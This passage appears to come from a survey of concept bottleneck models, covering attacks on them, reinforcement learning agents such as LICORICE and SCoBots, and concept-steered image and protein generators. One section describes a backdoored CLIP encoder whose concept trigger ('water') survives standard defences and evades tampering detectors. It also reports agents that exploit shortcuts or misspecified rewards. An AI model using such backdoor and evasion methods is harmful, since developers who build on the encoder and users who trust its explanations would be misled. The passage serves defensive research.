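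These limits help only if g's concept predictions are hard to change. The pixel search by Raman and colleagues showed that they can be easy to change even when g is perfectly accurate. A bottleneck model also has many more outputs to protect, since an attacker can target any of the 112 concepts as well as the label.

Evidence is also mixed for image changes that weren't designed as attacks. A bottleneck helped on birds with shuffled backgrounds but not on generated bird images, and we can't infer much from either result about an attacker who searches for the worst change. A direct test would compare how often the label flips in models with and without a bottleneck, using the same backbone and allowing the same amount of change to each image.

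### The risk of a shared vision-language model

Many bottleneck models rely on CLIP, whose weights are public, so an attacker can study most of the system without access to the developer's model. If g is a frozen public encoder followed by a small linear layer, the only part of g the attacker doesn't know is the linear layer. A weakness in the encoder could also affect every bottleneck model built on it.

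Tampering with the encoder could spread in the same way. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time when training could change more than the last six layers of CLIP's image encoder, and less often when it could change fewer. The backdoor therefore seems to depend on changes inside the encoder, not just in the final classifier. A developer who downloaded the tampered encoder and added a bottleneck might inherit the backdoor, although Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

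The effect of tampering with CLIP depends on the design. In LaBo, a tampered copy could distort the concept scores whenever the trigger is in the picture. In Label-free CBM, g would learn any errors in the scores that CLIP gave the training images, and keep them after CLIP is no longer used. If a tampered encoder represents every picture of water as if it showed a boat, the concept scores may also describe a boat. The explanation would then agree with the wrong label, so a user comparing the two would not notice the error.

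Hu and colleagues tested five standard defences and found that they offered little protection against this kind of trigger. The defences cut the success rate of a conventional patch trigger to about 3% or less on all three datasets, but the concept trigger's success rate stayed above 80% in every test. Two methods for detecting tampered image encoders also failed to identify the backdoored models reliably. Both search for a small patch that sets off the backdoor, and no such patch exists when the trigger is a concept like water.

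## Can reinforcement learning agents and generative models use concept bottlenecks?

Researchers have also put concept bottlenecks into agents, which choose actions, and into generative models, which produce images or other data. Each raises a problem that classifiers don't have. An agent changes its own training data as it learns, and a generative model has to produce far more detail than any list of concepts describes.

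### What changes for an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from a reward, a number that scores the results of its actions. Its policy is the rule that turns the current state, such as a frame of a video game, into an action. With a bottleneck, the policy is

π(s) = f(g(s))

where g predicts concepts from the state s, and f chooses an action from those concepts alone. Joint training minimises L_RL + λL_C, the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm plus the weighted concept loss. No list of correct actions exists to train f on, so the agent has to find good ones by trial and error.

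Concept labels are harder to supply for an agent than for a classifier, because the training states aren't fixed in advance. Suppose an agent has to fetch a key and open a door. Early in training it seldom opens the door, so the labels collected then will include few open doors. As the agent improves, it reaches states that the concept predictor g has hardly been trained on. Labelling every state it visits would solve this, but training often takes millions of states. In a simulated game, the program can supply the labels automatically because it already stores where everything is, but a robot has no such source.

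### Learning from a few hundred labelled states

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduced the number of labels by alternating between labelling and training. One of their games, DoorKey, is the key-and-door task on a small grid, with 12 concepts such as the agent's position and whether the door is open. They allowed 300 labelled states, split over two rounds. Each round has four steps:

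1. The agent plays with its current policy and keeps each state with a probability of 10%, until it has 1,500. Skipping most states avoids long runs of nearly identical frames.
2. Five concept predictors vote on every stored state. If three predict "door closed" and two predict "door open", their disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The annotator labels the 20 states with the most disagreement, the five predictors are retrained, and this repeats until the round's 150 labels are used up.
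3. The main concept predictor g trains on all the labels so far.
4. g is frozen, and f trains on its outputs with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

This is sequential training repeated as the agent improves, so the reward never affects g.

The table compares LICORICE with the best of three simpler ways to use the same number of labels. Each reward is a percentage of the reward PPO achieved when it received the true concepts. In the cart-pole game, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

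| Game | Labelled states | Reward, LICORICE | Reward, best simpler method | Reward, labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 100% | 36% | 6% |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 89% | 83% |
| Moving obstacles | 300 | 99% | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 100% | 96% | 22% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 100% | 98% | 13% |

A jointly trained agent with a label for every state earned 97% to 100%, but used 1 million to 15 million labelled states. For DoorKey, it used 4 million states, which had 48 million concept values. At 1.2 seconds per value, the speed of the expert in the robotics study, labelling them would take 16,000 hours. Labelling the 300 states that LICORICE used would take a little over one hour.

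Repeated rounds mattered most on cart-pole, where the agent earned only 53% after a single round. On DoorKey, the agent earned as much reward after one round as after two, but g got 9% of the concepts wrong after one round and 5% after two.

High reward doesn't show that the concepts are right. On Pong, 1,000 labelled states were enough for 99% of the reward, although g got 65% of the concepts wrong. A person reading the agent's concepts would therefore often see wrong values even when it played well. Many of these errors may be near misses, because each Pong concept has between 88 and 704 possible values and only an exact match counted as correct. Because f trained on g's outputs, it could also have adapted to consistent mistakes.

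The last column of the table uses labels from GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024. It mislabeled 13% of the concepts in the obstacle game and 30% in DoorKey, but over 80% in Boxing and Pong, which require exact positions or speeds worked out from several frames. Newer models may do better.

Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of correcting concepts. They damaged the concept predictions at random, for instance by changing each discrete concept with a probability of 20%, which greatly reduced the reward. The reward recovered when they restored the true values one concept at a time. In DoorKey, changing only the "door open" concept changed the agent's next move.

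### How do the scores compare with unconstrained agents?

The LICORICE percentages don't measure the cost of the bottleneck, because the agent they are compared with also received concepts. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the more direct comparison on nine Atari video games. Their agents, called SCoBots, have two bottlenecks in a row:

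frame → objects → relations → action

The first bottleneck holds each object's properties, such as its position and size. The second holds relations between objects, such as the distance from the player to the ball. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and an algorithm then converts the network into a readable decision tree. In a skiing game, for example, the tree makes the agent steer right when the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

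The relations matter more for a tree than for a network. A tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it can't easily test whether the ball is above the paddle if it has only their separate heights. A network can subtract one height from the other itself. Removing the relations lowered the tree agents' scores on six games, but clearly hurt the network agents on only one.

The table gives average game scores. The pixel agent is an ordinary network trained on the frames. For the guided SCoBots, a person removed irrelevant concepts and, in some games, added an extra reward.

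| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Pixel agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
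| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The SCoBots match or beat the pixel agents on most games, but they had the large advantage of getting objects from the game's memory instead of learning to detect them in images. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a worse detector by hiding 5% of objects and blurring the positions of the rest, and performance dropped noticeably only on Kangaroo. They ran this test on the network version, not the decision trees. The pixel agents were also weaker than they can be, since they scored 10,433 on Asterix and 13,297 on Kangaroo with older game settings. The table therefore shows that a policy can play well from named objects and relations, but not that it would play as well if it also had to extract them from pixels.

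A later paper, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), presents a complete pipeline from images to actions for Atari games, with object detectors trained without labels and a set of rules as the policy.

### A wrong strategy in Pong

The strongest result for SCoBots is the discovery of a flaw in Pong, a game that researchers had used for years. The decision tree based its moves mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the computer opponent follows the ball, so the opponent's height and the ball's height are more than 99% correlated.

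To check this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and the ordinary pixel agents fell to the level of random play. In saliency maps, the pixel agents had appeared to use the ball as well as both paddles, but the maps did not show how much the agents depended on the opponent.

Deleting the opponent from the list of objects fixed the problem. An agent trained on the shortened list played well in both versions of the game. The same fix would be difficult in a pixel agent, which has no separate unit for the opponent.

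In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top and rescue a young kangaroo, but the game's own reward gives more points for punching monkeys on the bottom floor. An extra reward for progress towards the top led the guided agents to finish the level every time, while the unguided and pixel agents never did. The concepts made this reward easy to write, because it could refer directly to the player's position.

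### Finding out whether agents cooperate

When there are several agents, concepts can also describe teammates. Niko Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), trains such policies with the joint loss and reports that they perform about as well as ordinary policies. It uses interventions mainly to study behaviour. Grupen overwrites a concept with an uninformative value, such as 0, rather than the correct one, and measures how much reward the team loses.

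In one task, two agents cook tomato soup in a kitchen with ingredients and tools on both sides. Some pairs learned to divide the work, with one agent filling the pot and the other delivering the soup. Overwriting everything these agents predicted about each other made their reward collapse. Other pairs worked separately on opposite sides and lost no reward from the same change. Overwriting an agent's concepts about itself can similarly reveal that it does no useful work, because the change doesn't hurt the team.

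When Grupen overwrote one concept at a time, only the direction the teammate was facing mattered. This might have been an artifact of the fixed replacement value, so he also tried directions that occur in normal play and got the same result. Agents retrained without that concept came to depend on whether the teammate was carrying soup. This reliance on a single signal may be one reason such agents often cooperate badly with new partners.

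Leakage could distort this test, because the values of other concepts could also carry information about a teammate. Overwriting the teammate concepts would then not remove all of that information, and two cooperating agents could look independent. A large fall in reward is therefore stronger evidence of cooperation than an unchanged reward is of independence.

Overwriting concepts can also mislead when agents affect one another indirectly. In a game where agents pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a river, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 fell together, as if they were cooperating. Grupen compared the effects of all the interventions using a regression that keeps only the strongest links, and it linked agent 1 to agent 4, which cleaned the river, but not to agent 2. Without accurate concepts about the river or agent 4, agent 1 wandered into agent 2 and blocked its way.

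Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that correcting a team's concept predictions to their true values partly made up for the differences between a simulation and the real world. They also report that learning concepts made training more stable and reduced the experience it required. Their method needed millions of labels in the LICORICE comparison.

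### Why a generator needs more than its concepts

An image generator turns random numbers into a picture. If those numbers could affect the picture only through eight yes-or-no concepts, the generator could produce only 2⁸ = 256 different pictures. A generator also has to draw details that a classifier can ignore, such as the background and the angle of a face. It therefore needs a second channel for everything the concepts leave out, similar to the side channels that some classifiers use.

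As in those classifiers, the extra channel can make interventions useless. If it also encodes whether the face is smiling, the generator can ignore the "smiling" concept, so training has to keep information about the named concepts out of the extra channel.

Ismail and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck generative models (CBGMs) in 2023. Partway through the generator, a CBGM represents the concepts as learned vectors, much as a concept embedding model does. It combines these with a vector for the unnamed content, and the remaining layers generate the image from the result. Training adds a concept loss and an orthogonality loss to the generator's usual loss. The orthogonality loss penalises similarity between the concept vector u and the unnamed vector v, measured by the cosine (u · v) / (‖u‖‖v‖).

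If u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6, so training pushes the two apart until they are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. But perpendicular vectors can still carry the same information, so the loss removes only simple copying. Suppose u is (1, 0) for a smile and (−1, 0) otherwise, while v is (0, 1) for a smile and (0, −1) otherwise. The cosine is 0 for every image, yet v still shows whether the person is smiling.

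### How often does changing a concept change the image?

The usual measure is steerability. Researchers switch on a concept in generated images that lack it and count how often a separate classifier then detects it. On CelebA faces with eight concepts, a CBGM succeeded 25.6% of the time when built on a GAN (a generator trained to fool a second network that looks for fakes) and 13.8% when built on a diffusion model (which starts from noise and removes it in steps). The best older methods in the comparison reached 9.2% and 7.2%, so the bottleneck helped, but most attempts still failed. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, couldn't reproduce the CBGM results with the released code, which makes these figures less certain.

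Earlier methods trained variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress images and rebuild them, to learn separate, adjustable concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues note that these methods require training from scratch and don't transfer to GANs.

### Adding a bottleneck to a finished generator

CBGMs also need training from scratch on real images with concept labels. Kulkarni and colleagues instead freeze a trained generator and insert a small autoencoder between two of its layers. The encoder E turns the internal features w into concept logits and 40 unnamed numbers. The decoder D turns these back into features w′, which the rest of the generator uses to produce the image.

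Three kinds of loss train the autoencoder. The first keeps w′ and the new image close to the originals. The second trains E to match the concepts that an existing classifier detects in the generated image, so this stage needs no real images. The third simulates interventions by swapping the two logits of a yes-or-no concept, such as 2.1 for "smiling" and −0.7 for "not smiling". Both the classifier and E should then detect the changed concept.

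The simulated interventions help keep concept information out of the 40 unnamed numbers. These numbers stay the same during a swap, so if they encoded a smile, the image wouldn't change enough and the loss would be high. Swapping also means the user doesn't have to choose a new logit.

A second kind of intervention uses a method borrowed from adversarial attacks to search for a small change to w that makes E predict the desired concepts. It doesn't use the decoder. Kulkarni and colleagues built on this to develop a simpler tool, the concept controller, which consists only of a concept predictor and the search. The table shows steerability.

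| Generator and images | CBGM | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with search | Controller with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, faces | 25.6% | 47.3% | 61.1% | 51.1% |
| GAN, birds | 21.3% | 20.9% | 46.0% | 48.9% |
| Diffusion, faces | 13.8% | 23.7% | 38.1% | 41.5% |
| Diffusion, birds | 14.8% | 25.6% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| StyleGAN2, larger faces | | 40.3% | 61.7% | 68.0% |
| StyleGAN2, larger birds | | 10.5% | 65.1% | 44.7% |

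In every row, the search did better than swapping the logits. But the controller isn't a bottleneck, since the image never passes through its concepts. Its results show that a user can steer a generator without a bottleneck. With a bottleneck, the generator actually draws the image from the displayed concepts, together with the 40 unnamed numbers.

Training the autoencoder on one V100 graphics processor took 14 hours for StyleGAN2, a high-quality GAN, and 29.5 hours for a diffusion model. Training the controller took 6 and 8.3 hours, respectively. Kulkarni and colleagues estimate that CBGM training takes 50 and 240 hours, based on the time needed to train the generators themselves. The time saved depends on already having a trained generator.

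Passing every image through the autoencoder lowers image quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better. On the larger faces, it rose from 7.66 to 9.52 with the autoencoder but only to 7.67 with the search, because the image then doesn't pass through the decoder.

The main results also depend on human labels, because the classifiers that supplied the concepts were trained on labelled photographs. When CLIP supplied the concepts without any labelled examples, the autoencoder's steerability on the larger faces fell from 40.3% to 20.6%, and its concept accuracy fell from 86.0% to 67.3%. The simulated interventions were most useful in this setting, where steerability without them was only 6.5%.

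### Designing proteins

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applies the CBGM losses to protein sequences. Its model learns by filling in hidden parts of a sequence, and its concepts are properties of the protein. Many proteins lack measurements for most properties, so the concept loss skips the missing values. The orthogonality loss again separates the named properties from everything else.

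To design a protein, a user changes the value of a property and the model generates a new sequence. The paper reports changes in the chosen property three times as large as those of other methods, with models of 24 million to 3 billion parameters. A laboratory test is needed to determine whether a new protein can be made and functions as intended.

### What counts as success

A reinforcement learning agent's concepts describe its actual surroundings, so their values can be right or wrong. If a user sets "door open" when the door is closed, the agent may walk into it. A correction should therefore match the world and improve the reward. With a generative model, users set concepts to request changes, so the values don't have to match the original image. Setting "smiling" on a serious face succeeds if the new image shows a smile, still looks real and is otherwise the same.

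Reward and steerability both miss some failures. The Pong agents earned high rewards with a strategy that failed once the opponent was hidden, so agents also need testing in altered environments. When steerability is measured, a new smile counts as a success even if the hair colour changes with it, as Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge. Developers can detect changes to other named concepts by running a classifier on the images before and after each edit, but a person still has to check for unwanted changes to anything unnamed.
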